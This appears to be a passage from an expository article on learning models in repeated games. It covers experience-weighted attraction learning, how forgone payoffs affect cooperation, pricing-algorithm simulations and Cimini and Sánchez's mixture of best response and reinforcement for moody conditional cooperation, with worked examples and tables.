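Noise makes cooperation collapse at a lower δ, as long as the players start out cooperating often enough, but the collapse is still abrupt. With an effective sensitivity of 1, there is no cooperative state to collapse, and δ hardly matters. Players cooperate 21% of the time if they ignore forgone payoffs and 23% if they give them full weight, mostly because their choices are so random.

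These calculations smooth over the luck of individual rounds, which can break up cooperation that would otherwise last. Simulations by Pangallo and colleagues suggest the smoothing usually makes little difference, but only for players with δ = 1. There is less reason to trust it at lower values of δ, where players learn most from the action they happened to choose.

Their equations also treat cooperating and defecting as the only options players can learn about. They point out that this is less realistic in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where people often use strategies such as tit for tat. The results may apply better to large populations in which people keep meeting strangers.

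### What happens in other games

Players with a low δ cooperate because they fail to notice that another action would have paid more, not because they care about the joint payoff. This failure can also hurt them. In a coordination game that Pangallo and colleagues analyse, both players would gain by matching each other's action, but they can get stuck on different actions if δ is below 1/5. If δ is above 1/4, they always end up matching.

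Noise has a more consistent effect. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* proves that, at any δ, players all come to favour the risk-dominant action if they are insensitive enough to attractions or forget quickly enough. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the action that earns more against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Players come to favour it even if everyone would earn more by coordinating on the other action.

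Pangallo and colleagues found that noise and forgetting can instead help players escape an inefficient equilibrium. The two results are compatible because in Pangallo's symmetric games the efficient action is also risk-dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, noise and forgetting favour defection, which earns more against a random partner.

Memory has a less obvious effect in games without a stable pair of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Players with δ = 1 may settle into choosing at random, which is the equilibrium, or keep chasing each other in cycles:

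| Attractions | λ | Short memory (φ = 0.5) | Long memory (φ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate (κ = 1) | 0.5 | Settle | Cycle |
| Average (κ = 0) | 2 | Cycle | Settle |

These entries come from the stability condition that Pangallo and colleagues derived. When attractions are averages, a long memory makes play more stable by reducing the influence of each new payoff. When attractions accumulate, new payoffs keep their full influence, and a long memory lets old payoffs build up until one action dominates. Forgetting keeps the attractions closer together. For κ between 0 and 1, a longer memory makes play more stable if 1 − φ is greater than κ and less stable if 1 − φ is smaller.

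### When sensitivity evolves

So far, λ has been fixed. In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) asked how sensitive to payoffs learners would become if more successful learners had more offspring.

In their main model, one of two players at a time compares their payoff with what the other action would have earned. The player then switches with probability

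1 / (1 + exp[−β × (forgone payoff − received payoff)]),

where β plays the same role as λ. These players have no attractions and remember nothing before the current round, but they take full account of the forgone payoff.

If both players have the same β, there is a simple formula for how often each outcome occurs. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation, each of the two one-sided outcomes and mutual defection occur in the proportions

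exp(−2β) : 1 : 1 : exp(β).

A player therefore cooperates 50% of the time when β = 0, 23% when β = 1, 11% when β = 2 and 0.7% when β = 5.

Couto and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 individuals who all started with a sensitivity, β, of 0 and passed it on with occasional small mutations. In most versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, β kept rising. More sensitive players defected more often and earned more than their less sensitive partners. As the more sensitive players took over the population, the average payoff fell.

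There was an exception when the gain from defecting on a cooperator was small compared with the gain from defecting on a defector. Cooperating then made the partner more likely to cooperate too, and this benefit could outweigh the small gain from defecting. Sensitivity stopped rising at a finite level, and players continued to cooperate occasionally.

Couto and colleagues also tested four special cases of EWA: fictitious play with random errors, a rule they call payoff-informed learning, and two kinds of reinforcement learning. For each rule, they found some games in which λ settled at a finite value. Finite values were especially common in games with more than one equilibrium, where a player who responds less sharply to payoffs can push a more responsive partner into accepting the equilibrium the first player prefers.

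They held each learning rule fixed and let only the sensitivity evolve. So their results explain why evolution might produce noisy learners, but don't show whether it would favour players who ignore forgone payoffs.

### Pricing algorithms with and without forgone payoffs

The most direct comparison comes from simulations of software that sets prices. Two competing firms often face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

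Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared two ways for the software to learn. Each algorithm keeps a score for every price and charges the one with the highest score. Under asynchronous learning, it updates only the score of the price it charged. Under synchronous learning, it also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, and updates all the scores. In both cases

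new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × profit,

where a is the speed of learning.

To see why this matters, suppose there are only two prices, with profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a = 0.5. Both firms start with a score of 8 for the high price and 7 for the low one. These high starting scores make the algorithms try both prices, because actual profits are at first lower than the scores. The table gives the price both firms charge in each round, followed by the new scores for the high and low prices.

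| Round | Asynchronous: price charged | Scores (high, low) | Synchronous: price charged | Scores (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 5.50, 7.00 | High | 5.50, 6.00 |
| 2 | Low | 5.50, 4.00 | Low | 2.75, 3.50 |
| 3 | High | 4.25, 4.00 | Low | 1.38, 2.25 |
| 4 | High | 3.63, 4.00 | Low | 0.69, 1.63 |
| 5 | Low | 3.63, 2.50 | Low | 0.34, 1.31 |
| 6 | High | 3.31, 2.50 | Low | 0.17, 1.16 |

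The asynchronous firms charged the high price from round 6 onwards. They happened to try each price in the same rounds as each other, so they learned that the high price earns about 3 and the low price about 1. Neither found out that it could earn 5 by undercutting the other. The synchronous firms calculated this after the first round and never charged the high price again.

Asker and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulated market, where synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous learning to near-monopoly prices. Adding some simple economic reasoning to the asynchronous algorithms changed the prices considerably. Their algorithms gave no weight to future profits, so the high prices did not depend on a plan to punish undercutting.

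*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains this mathematically. Two algorithms that update their scores for both prices equally should converge on the lower price, but if they update only the score for the price they charged, they can become coupled and tend to raise and lower their prices together. Coupled algorithms have two stationary regions, though, and high prices are not guaranteed. In the example above, if both firms charge the low price and their scores for the high price have fallen below 1, they will never raise prices again.

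*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports that synchronous algorithms are also less likely to end up colluding when they bid in auctions.

Asynchronous learning is close to EWA with δ = 0, except that it leaves the score of an unchosen action unchanged, while EWA with δ = 0 moves that action's attraction towards zero if φ is below 1. Adding 10 to every profit and every starting score in an asynchronous algorithm therefore adds 10 to all later scores and does not affect which price it charges. The simulations thus show that ignoring forgone payoffs can sustain cooperation even when the learning rule does not depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale.

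## Why the two rules are hard to merge for conditional strategies

The players in the last section learned about two actions, cooperating and defecting, and kept an attraction for each. Cimini and Sánchez study players who follow a rule based on what they and their neighbours did in the previous round. These players learn by adjusting the numbers in the rule, and EWA has no obvious way to adjust them.

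### Moody conditional cooperation

The rule is called moody conditional cooperation, and it has three parameters, q, p and r. If x is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, then

probability of cooperating after own defection = q

probability of cooperating after own cooperation = px + r.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) inferred from the choices of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network that players respond to their neighbours if they have just cooperated but ignore them if they have just defected.

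All three parameters lie between 0 and 1, and p + r must not exceed 1, because the probability px + r equals p + r when every neighbour cooperates. *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour* instead uses the number of cooperating neighbours rather than their share, and caps the probability at 1.

*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) uses values equivalent to q = 0.2, p = 0.4 and r = 0.4 as representative of people's behaviour. Suppose Ann has these values and ten neighbours. If she and two neighbours have just cooperated, she cooperates again with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 48%. If she and eight neighbours have, the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 72%. If she has just defected, the probability that she cooperates next is 20% in both cases.

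Her own last action therefore matters a lot. If x stays the same, her long-run rate of cooperation is the one at which her switches in the two directions balance:

long-run rate of cooperation = q / (1 + q − px − r).

This gives 28% when two neighbours always cooperate and 42% when eight do.

With a single partner, a player with q = 0, p = 1 and r = 0 who starts by cooperating plays grim. No values of q, p and r produce tit for tat, because a tit-for-tat player still responds to the partner after defecting. People may also do this. In the experiments reported in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, participants cooperated more when others had cooperated, whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. Cimini and Sánchez replaced q with sx + q, where s is a fourth parameter, and found that the level of cooperation hardly changed.

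### Too many strategies to score

Keeping an attraction for every option works for two actions, but q, p and r can take any value in a continuous range.

Dividing the range into steps of 0.1 would give 11 values of q and 66 permitted combinations of p and r, or 726 strategies. Steps of 0.01 would give 520,251. A player with δ = 0 would learn about a strategy only by trying it, and what they learned about q = 0.30 would not affect the attraction of q = 0.31.

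A single round also reveals little about a strategy. If Ann has just defected, her next choice depends only on q, so its payoff can't show whether her p and r are good. If she has just cooperated, her next choice depends only on px + r. When half her neighbours cooperate, p = 0.4 and r = 0.4 give a 60% chance of cooperating, and so do p = 0.8 and r = 0.2. A good payoff in the next round is therefore equally good evidence for both pairs.

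### What another strategy would have earned

To give an unused strategy its forgone payoff, Ann would need to know what she would have earned by following it. For one round this is easy. With the payoffs from the network simulations, defecting earns half a point more per neighbour than cooperating, so

expected payoff per neighbour = payoff from defecting − 0.5 × probability of cooperating.

The less a strategy cooperates, the better it scores on this measure, so always defecting scores best. Cimini and Sánchez point out that players who picked the best parameters outright would immediately set q, p and r to 0. For this reason, their model lets best-response players move only a small step at a time.

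Over many rounds, however, Ann's strategy also affects how often others cooperate. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez show how to calculate this effect when both players' strategies are known. A round between two players has four possible outcomes, and the strategies determine the probability of each outcome given the previous one. For example, if both players have the representative values, mutual cooperation follows mutual cooperation with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These probabilities determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and therefore the average payoff.

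The table applies this method to Ann and a single partner, using the payoffs from the network simulations. The first and last rows use the values that Grujić and colleagues fitted to two successive experiments.

| Partner's q, p and r | Ann's average payoff if she uses the same strategy | Ann's average payoff if she always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26, 0.16, 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
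| 0.21, 0.64, 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Against the partner in the last row, who responds strongly to cooperation, Ann earns almost twice as much by using the same conditional strategy as by always defecting. But the one-round calculation favours always defecting in all three cases.

The forgone payoff of a strategy, which is what a player would have earned by using it, depends on how her partner would have responded. She can't observe that, so she has to infer her partner's strategy from a limited record of play.

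### One action for all neighbours

On a network, Ann can't reward one neighbour and punish another, because she takes the same action towards all of them. This weakens her influence on each neighbour, but she gives up just as much by cooperating.

Suppose Ann has one partner, who has just cooperated and has p = 0.4. If Ann cooperated too, the partner is 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round than if she had defected. A partner's cooperation gives Ann 1.5 points, so by cooperating she loses 0.5 points in this round and gains 0.6 points on average in the next.

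Now suppose Ann has ten neighbours with p = 0.4, and all of them have just cooperated. She is only a tenth of each neighbour's neighbourhood, so her cooperation makes each of them 4 percentage points more likely to cooperate again. The total gain is still 0.6 points, but she now gives up 10 × 0.5 = 5 points by cooperating.

The strategic calculation also becomes much harder as the group grows. Two players have four possible joint outcomes, but a group of 11 has 2,048. Grujić and colleagues analysed groups of up to five players and then the limit of infinitely large groups. In most networks, an exact calculation would have to include more than 11 players, because Ann's neighbours respond to their own neighbours, whose actions she may not see.

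### Different information and different parameters

EWA can use both received and forgone payoffs to update the same attraction because both are measured in points, but the two rules that Cimini and Sánchez use have no common score.

Suppose Ann and eight of her ten neighbours cooperate, and she earns an average of 0.7 points per neighbour. Reinforcement learning makes her more inclined to cooperate because 0.7 exceeds her aspiration level of 0.5, while best response makes her less inclined to because defecting would have earned 1.2.

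The size of a change also means something different under each rule. Reinforcement moves a probability further when the payoff is more satisfying or more disappointing, while best response moves it by a fixed step, b, no matter how much more the other action would have earned.

The two rules don't even always change the same parameters:

| Ann's last two actions, in order | Reinforcement changes | Best response changes |
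|---|---|---|
| D, D | q | q |
| D, C | q | p and r |
| C, D | p and r | q |
| C, C | p and r | p and r |

Reinforcement changes the parameters that produced Ann's last action, because it depends on that action's result, whereas best response changes the parameters that will determine her next action. For example, if she has just switched from defecting to cooperating, reinforcement changes q, which produced the switch, and best response changes p and r, which will determine what she does next.

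### Learning about whole strategies

One solution is to give players a short list of complete strategies and let them keep an attraction for each. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning With Repeated-Game Strategies*, adapted self-tuning EWA in this way for two-player games. Camerer and Ho had already acknowledged in their original paper that people do not always learn about single actions.

The list contains 26 strategies, each a finite automaton with one or two states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's latest action determines the next state. Grim and tit for tat, for example, both have a cooperative state and a defecting state, but only tit for tat can return from defecting to cooperating.

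Players keep the same strategy for a block of rounds and update their attractions only when the block ends. This gives a strategy time to affect the partner's behaviour. The received payoff is the average over the block.

The forgone payoffs take more work:

1. For each of the partner's 26 possible strategies, the player counts how many of the most recent rounds in a row it can explain, up to a maximum of 60.
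2. The player divides each count by the total of all the counts. The result is the believed probability that the partner is using that strategy.
3. The player calculates what each of their own unused strategies would earn on average against each possible partner strategy, continuing from its current state.
4. The player averages these payoffs, weighting them by the probabilities from step 2.

Ioannou and Romero replace the forgone-payoff weight δ with an all-or-nothing rule. A forgone payoff counts in full if it is at least as high as the received payoff, and otherwise counts as 0.

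Suppose Ann and Bob play with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each can use only tit for tat, always cooperate or always defect. Ann always defects for a ten-round block. Bob cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine, so Ann earns 14 points, or 1.4 a round.

Tit for tat explains all ten of Bob's actions, always defecting explains the last nine, and always cooperating does not explain even the latest one. Ann therefore believes that Bob plays tit for tat with probability 10/19 and always defects with probability 9/19. She works out what her other strategies would earn over ten rounds, knowing that a tit-for-tat partner would begin by defecting. The last column assumes her three attractions all started at 1.5, with N(0) = 1 and λ = 4, as in Ioannou and Romero's simulations.

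| Ann's strategy | Average against tit for tat | Average against always defect | Payoff she uses in the update | Probability that she chooses it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.74 | 49% |
| Always cooperate | 2.7 | 0 | 1.42 | 26% |
| Always defect | – | – | 1.40 (received) | 25% |

If Ann had learned about actions instead, cooperating would have had a forgone payoff of 3 in the first round and 0 in each later round, an average of 0.3. Taking Bob's possible reactions into account raises the estimate to 1.42 and makes tit for tat her most likely next choice.

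Ioannou and Romero simulated 1,000 pairs in each of four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.

| Game | The players' problem | Most common strategies | Usual outcome | Median rounds until payoffs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays more in a single round | Grim | Mutual cooperation | 10,750 |
| Battle of the Sexes | They need to choose different actions, but each prefers a different way of doing so | Two strategies that alternate between the actions | Taking turns | 11,400 |
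| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best, but only if the other cooperates | Win-stay lose-shift and grim | Mutual cooperation | 2,750 |
| Chicken | Each wants to exploit a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome | Win-stay lose-shift and grim | Mutual cooperation | 3,300 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two grim players made up 92% of the pairings over the last 1,000 rounds. A minority of pairs ended in permanent defection. The reason supports the argument for learning about strategies. A player's chance of updating in each round is 1 divided by the expected block length, which starts at 100 and shrinks when the player's payoffs differ from what they expected:

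new length = old length − (1 / old length) × payoff difference / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

The expected length changes slowly. If a player were always wrong by 1 point, it would take about 11,000 rounds to fall from 100 to 50. But pairs that still hadn't learned to cooperate after 31,000 rounds had such short blocks that they updated almost like action learners, and they ended up defecting.

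In a companion study, Ioannou and Romero compared learning models with data from people who played these four games. Models that learned about strategies matched people's behaviour substantially better than models that learned about actions, and self-tuning EWA did best. The study compared the payoffs people ended up with, so it doesn't show that people learn at the model's pace, and many experiments last only about a hundred rounds.

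### The cost of a strategy list

The modeller's choice of which strategies to list can determine whether players cooperate. Suppose two of Ioannou and Romero's players have cooperated for 60 rounds. Five strategies fit this record equally well: always cooperate, tit for tat, grim, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that punishes each defection for only one round. Each player divides nearly all of their belief equally among these five.

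Over the next 100 rounds, always defecting would earn an average of 4 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, 2.02 against tit for tat or grim, and 3 against either of the other two. The average across the five strategies is 2.8, less than the 3 points from continuing to cooperate. If the modeller had left tit for tat and grim off the list, the average would be 3.3 and always defecting would look better, even though the players' behaviour would have been the same in all 60 rounds.

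More data would not necessarily solve this problem, because players who always cooperate never find out how their partner would punish a defection. More generally, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proves, roughly, that in a large class of infinitely repeated games, players can't always learn to predict every strategy they consider possible if those strategies are varied enough and include best responses to the players' own beliefs. A short list of candidate strategies avoids this difficulty by excluding most others.

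A model can also avoid inferring the partner's strategy by using only the payoffs a player receives. Ioannou and Romero mention an earlier model by Hanaki and colleagues that applies reinforcement learning to repeated-game strategies in this way, but it leaves out the belief-learning half of EWA.

The 26 automata are also much simpler than moody conditional cooperation. They never choose at random, so none of them can represent a player who cooperates 20% of the time after defecting. Grim's success may depend on the absence of mistakes, since one accidental defection would permanently end cooperation between two grim players. Ioannou and Romero did not include such mistakes but recommend testing them.

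The method would also be hard to use on a network. With one partner, each state of a strategy needs two instructions, one for each action the partner might take. With ten neighbours, each state needs eleven, one for each possible number of cooperators from 0 to 10. This raises the number of different strategies with one or two states from 26 to more than eight million, and a player would still have to infer what each neighbour is doing.

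### Teaching players who learn

In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) still assigned attractions to actions but added players who understand how others learn. In a repeated game, such a player can give up some payoff now to change what a learner will do later. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching.

They applied the idea to trust games in which one borrower meets a series of lenders. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay it. Suppose the borrower earns 3 points by repaying, 5 by defaulting and 1 without a loan. Lenders lend at first but stop for good after a default. A short-sighted borrower defaults immediately and earns 5 + 7 × 1 = 12 points over eight rounds. A farsighted borrower repays seven times and defaults on the last loan, earning 7 × 3 + 5 = 26.

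In the full model, the lenders learn by EWA, and the farsighted borrower predicts how each of its choices will change the lenders' attractions. The borrower can therefore repay without being innately honest, and the lenders can come to trust it even if they have no theory of its strategy.

*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* tested a version of this model on about 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions. The model fitted modestly better than quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose with some randomness but correctly anticipate how often others will choose each action. This is fairly weak evidence for teaching, since a model with no learners did almost as well. In a later version, from *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho), this kind of equilibrium is a special case of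 the teaching model, so the teaching model has the same built-in advantage in fit that EWA has over reinforcement learning and belief learning.

Teaching is less useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ioannou and Romero argue that an adaptive player will defect whatever the teacher does, because defection is always the best response. The teacher knows this and defects too.

Their argument applies to learners who give forgone payoffs full weight. A learner with a lower δ can be taught to cooperate, but the teacher may then take advantage. Suppose the learner has δ = 0.5 and λ = 1 and accumulates attractions without forgetting, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each round of mutual cooperation increases cooperation's lead over defection by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points. If the lead starts at zero, it reaches 10 points after 20 such rounds, and the learner then defects about once in 22,000 rounds.

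If the teacher then defects while the learner cooperates, the lead falls by only 0.5 points, because the learner receives 0 and would have received 1 for defecting. The teacher can restore the lead by cooperating in the next round. A teacher who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 4 points a round, while the learner averages 1.5. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3, so a farsighted player has a reason to teach the learner to cooperate but no reason to cooperate every round in return.

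Teaching models also require extra assumptions about what share of players are farsighted, how much those players care about later rounds and how well they understand the others' learning. In the trust games, the share of people who are simply honest also matters. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models* measured that share in a separate experiment with one-shot games, rather than estimating it from the choices the model is meant to explain. Using self-tuning EWA for the learners also reduces the number of parameters.

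However, adding a teacher does not give the learners conditional strategies. They still keep attractions for actions, and nothing in the model changes q, p or r. On a network, a teacher would also have to predict how ten learners will respond to the same action while each also learns from other neighbours.

Cimini and Sánchez keep the three continuous parameters, q, p and r, but drop attractions. They calculate how best response and reinforcement would each change the parameters, then add the two changes in fixed proportions. Their players don't need a list of strategies or beliefs about how others will react, but the best-response part still uses one-round forgone payoffs, so it always pushes towards defection.

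## A linear mixture of best response and reinforcement

Cimini and Sánchez call their mixture EWA updating and give the full rule in the supplement to their paper. Players apply the rule after every round.

### The best-response part

The player first looks at x, the share of neighbours who cooperated in the round just played, and calculates what each action would have earned against them. With the payoffs from the network simulations, cooperating earns 1.5x − 0.5 per neighbour and defecting earns 1.5x. The player then calculates what their strategy would earn on average if the neighbours did the same again:

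after defecting: average payoff = q × payoff of C + (1 − q) × payoff of D

after cooperating: average payoff = (px + r) × payoff of C + (1 − px − r) × payoff of D.

A player who has just defected compares q with q − b and q + b, where b is a small step, and keeps whichever gives the highest average. A player who has just cooperated compares five options: leaving p and r unchanged, or raising or lowering one of them by b.

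Defecting always earns more, so best response always makes the player less likely to cooperate. After a defection, the player lowers q by b until it reaches 0. After cooperation, lowering r by b reduces the probability of cooperating by b, while lowering p by b reduces it by only bx. The player therefore lowers r, unless every neighbour cooperated, in which case lowering p has the same effect. Best response rarely changes p until r is almost 0.

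The small steps make this gradual. With b = 0.01, a player with q = 0.3 needs 30 rounds of defection to bring q down to 0, whereas a full best response would take one round.

Belief learners can use the whole history of play, but these players use only the last round. Cimini and Sánchez give three reasons: the other learning rules they test also use only the last round; the current values of q, p and r already reflect earlier rounds; and best response leads to full defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the player believes. The third reason is the strongest, because a player who averaged x over all past rounds would nearly always lower the same parameter by the same amount.

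### The reinforcement part

Reinforcement starts with the stimulus s, which players calculate from their payoff per neighbour. With an aspiration level A of 1/2, no payoff is more than 1 point away from it, so

after defecting: s = 1.5x − 0.5

after cooperating: s = 1.5x − 1.

A defector is satisfied if more than a third of the neighbours cooperated, and a cooperator only if more than two thirds did.

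Reinforcement changes the parameters that produced the latest action, so what it changes depends on the last two actions:

| Last two actions, in order | If the latest payoff satisfied the player | If it disappointed the player |
|---|---|---|
| D, D | q falls | q rises |
| D, C | q rises | q falls |
| C, D | p and r fall | p and r rise |
| C, C | p and r rise | p and r fall |

The Bush-Mosteller formulas determine the size of each change. A parameter that rises moves a fraction ℓ × |s| of the way to 1, and a parameter that falls loses a fraction ℓ × |s| of its value, where |s| is the absolute value of the stimulus.

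The model updates p and r rather crudely. If no neighbours cooperated in the earlier round, the player's choice depended only on r, but the player updates p as well. The formulas also keep p and r each between 0 and 1 without limiting their sum. If p = 0.6 and r = 0.4, a satisfying second round of cooperation raises p + r above 1. Cimini and Sánchez required the starting values to sum to at most 1, and report that this constraint did not affect their results.

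### Adding the two changes

The mixing weight γ is the share given to reinforcement:

new q = q + γ × (reinforcement change in q) + (1 − γ) × (best-response change in q).

The same formula applies to p and r. Suppose Ann has q = 0.3 and has defected twice in a row, and two of her ten neighbours cooperated in the latest round. Let b = ℓ = 0.01, A = 1/2 and γ = 3/4.

1. Ann earned 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points per neighbour, so her stimulus is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.
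2. Defecting disappointed her, so reinforcement raises q by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0014.
3. Cooperating would have earned −0.2 points per neighbour. Her average payoff would be 0.150 with q = 0.30, 0.145 with q = 0.31 and 0.155 with q = 0.29, so best response lowers q by 0.01.
4. The total change is 0.75 × 0.0014 − 0.25 × 0.01 = −0.00145.

Ann becomes slightly less likely to cooperate, even though reinforcement has three quarters of the weight. The best-response change is about seven times as large as the reinforcement change, so reinforcement would need a weight above 0.877 to raise q in this round.

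The next table gives the total changes for all four pairs of actions, assuming that p and r are both 0.4.

| Last two actions | Neighbours who cooperated in the latest round | Change in q | Change in p | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, D | 2 of 10 | −0.00145 | 0 | 0 |
| D, D | 8 of 10 | −0.00408 | 0 | 0 |
| D, C | 2 of 10 | −0.00158 | 0 | −0.0025 |
| D, C | 8 of 10 | +0.00105 | 0 | −0.0025 |
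| C, D | 2 of 10 | −0.0025 | +0.0009 | +0.0009 |
| C, D | 8 of 10 | −0.0025 | −0.0021 | −0.0021 |
| C, C | 2 of 10 | 0 | −0.0021 | −0.0046 |
| C, C | 8 of 10 | 0 | +0.0009 | −0.0016 |

The two rules can push the same parameter in opposite directions only when Ann repeats an action. If she switches from defecting to cooperating and is satisfied, reinforcement raises q, while best response changes r in that round. All the changes in p come from reinforcement.

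Cimini and Sánchez usually set b equal to ℓ to make the two parts comparable. But best response changes a parameter by the full step b, while reinforcement changes it by ℓ multiplied by two numbers that are usually well below 1. In the eight cases above, before weighting, the reinforcement changes are 12–28% as large as the best-response changes.

The meaning of γ therefore depends on the step sizes. In the worked example, if b were 0.002 instead of 0.01 and γ were still 3/4, Ann's q would rise by 0.00055. With equal step sizes, γ would have to be 15/16 to give the two rules the same relative influence as in this case.

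Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, addresses a similar problem in combining two rules for large populations. Players respond to the size of payoff differences under one rule and only to which action is best under the other. In a simple weighted sum, the first rule would gain influence whenever payoffs were further apart. Golman prevents this by dividing that rule's payoff differences by the current gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Cimini and Sánchez's stimulus has a similar limit, but limiting the largest change does not make typical changes equal.

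### How close the mixture is to EWA

Cimini and Sánchez write that their formula "updates the strategies exactly like the original EWA does". The resemblance is that both add up a reinforcement influence and a belief-learning influence with weights that sum to 1. In EWA the weights are 1 − δ and δ, and here they are γ and 1 − γ. But most of the rest is different:

| | EWA | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|
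| What players adjust | An attraction for each action | q, p and r |
| How they choose | Logit choice between attractions | Cooperate with probability q or px + r |
| Weight of past experience | Set by φ, κ and N(t) | No separate parameters |
| Effect of a larger forgone payoff | A larger change | The same step, b |
| Standard for judging received payoffs | Zero on the payoff scale | The aspiration level A |

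If the temptation payoff T falls from 1.5 to 1.01 and the sucker's payoff S rises from −0.5 to −0.01, defecting gains only 0.01 points. For EWA players who accumulate attractions, the threshold for lasting cooperation, R/T, then rises from δ = 0.67 to δ = 0.99. In the linear mixture, best response pushes towards defection just as hard as before, because its step is fixed.

The mixture with γ = 1 differs from EWA with δ = 0 because standard EWA has no aspiration level. After Ann's two defections, reinforcement in the mixture makes her more willing to cooperate, whereas EWA with δ = 0 would strengthen defection.

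The mixture also has no growing experience weight. A given stimulus changes a given value of q by the same amount in round 1,000 as in round 1, whereas in EWA with φ = 1 and κ = 0, each new payoff has less influence as experience accumulates. Cimini and Sánchez omit initial attractions, experience and growth rates because they are not trying to match experimental results quantitatively. But the growth rate can also determine whether cooperation lasts, since EWA players who accumulate attractions can keep cooperating in some cases where those who average them cannot.

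The mixture has one advantage over EWA. In the mixture, players behave exactly as before if an experimenter adds 10 points to every payoff and to the aspiration level, or doubles all of these values. In EWA, doubling the payoffs has the same long-run effect as doubling the sensitivity λ.

Ansari, Montoya and Netzer (2012), in *Dynamic learning in behavioral games*, point out that EWA is not simply a weighted average of reinforcement learning and belief learning. This is consistent with the earlier result that EWA is an exact linear mixture, because that result holds κ fixed. Ansari and colleagues use a version of reinforcement learning in which attractions accumulate and a version of belief learning in which they are averaged, so the two rules differ in κ as well as δ.

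For example, after one round of mutual cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, starting attractions of 0, N(0) = 1 and φ = 0.9, their reinforcement learner has attractions of 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and their belief learner has 1.58 and 2.63. Averaging the two learners' attractions gives 2.29 for cooperating and 1.32 for defecting, but EWA with δ and κ both at 0.5 gives 2.07 and 1.72.

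Cimini and Sánchez's rule is therefore better described as a new learning rule based on the idea behind EWA. Subtracting an estimate of people's δ from 1 does not give a value of γ, so a δ of 1/4 does not correspond to a γ of 3/4.

### Other ways to mix the rules

A player could also keep a separate strategy for each rule and average their probabilities of cooperating, instead of combining the rules' changes to a single strategy. Suppose Ann keeps two copies of q, both starting at 0.3. The best-response copy falls to 0 after 30 defections. If the reinforcement copy stays at 0.3 and has three quarters of the weight, Ann still cooperates after 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% of her defections.

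Averaging probabilities limits how much best response can harm cooperation, because once best response's copy of q reaches 0, it can't reduce Ann's cooperation any further. In Cimini and Sánchez's mixture, by contrast, both rules change the same q, so best response keeps undoing what reinforcement has built up.

Alternatively, each person may follow only one rule. If a quarter of the players used best response and the rest used reinforcement, the best responders would end up always defecting, while the reinforcement learners could keep cooperating some of the time. Cimini and Sánchez simulated something close to this by adding permanent defectors to a population of reinforcement learners. When a fifth of the players always defected, cooperation fell from about 30% to 25%, but the distributions of q, p and r did not change.

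A population like this would have two distinct groups of strategies, one of them at q = 0. If everyone used the linear mixture, each player's strategy would reflect both best response and reinforcement. Average cooperation could be the same in both populations, so researchers would need to look at individual players to tell the populations apart.

A mixture of two learning rules also need not lead to an outcome between those of its parts, and in a five-action game that Golman constructed, it does not. Under the first rule, players copy another player's action only if it is currently the best. Under the second, they are more likely to copy an action the higher its payoff. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose action 2, and the same is true of actions 3 and 4. Action 5 is very bad, and action 1 looks best at first because players who choose it exploit those who choose action 5.

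As a payoff parameter in the game grows, almost every starting point leads to the following outcomes:

| How players learn | Where they end up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copy only the best action | Action 2 | Actions 3 and 4 disappear as fast as action 5, and action 2 does well without them |
| Copy better-paying actions more often | Action 3 | Actions 3 and 4 both spread at first, but action 3 gains more from its own popularity |
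| Use each rule some of the time | Action 4 | Actions 3 and 4 survive long enough to hold back action 2, and action 4 keeps its early lead |

The third result holds even if players use one of the rules very rarely. Golman designed the game to produce this effect, which can't happen in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where both rules and any mixture of them lead to defection. But it shows why Cimini and Sánchez had to simulate their mixture instead of averaging the results of best response and reinforcement.

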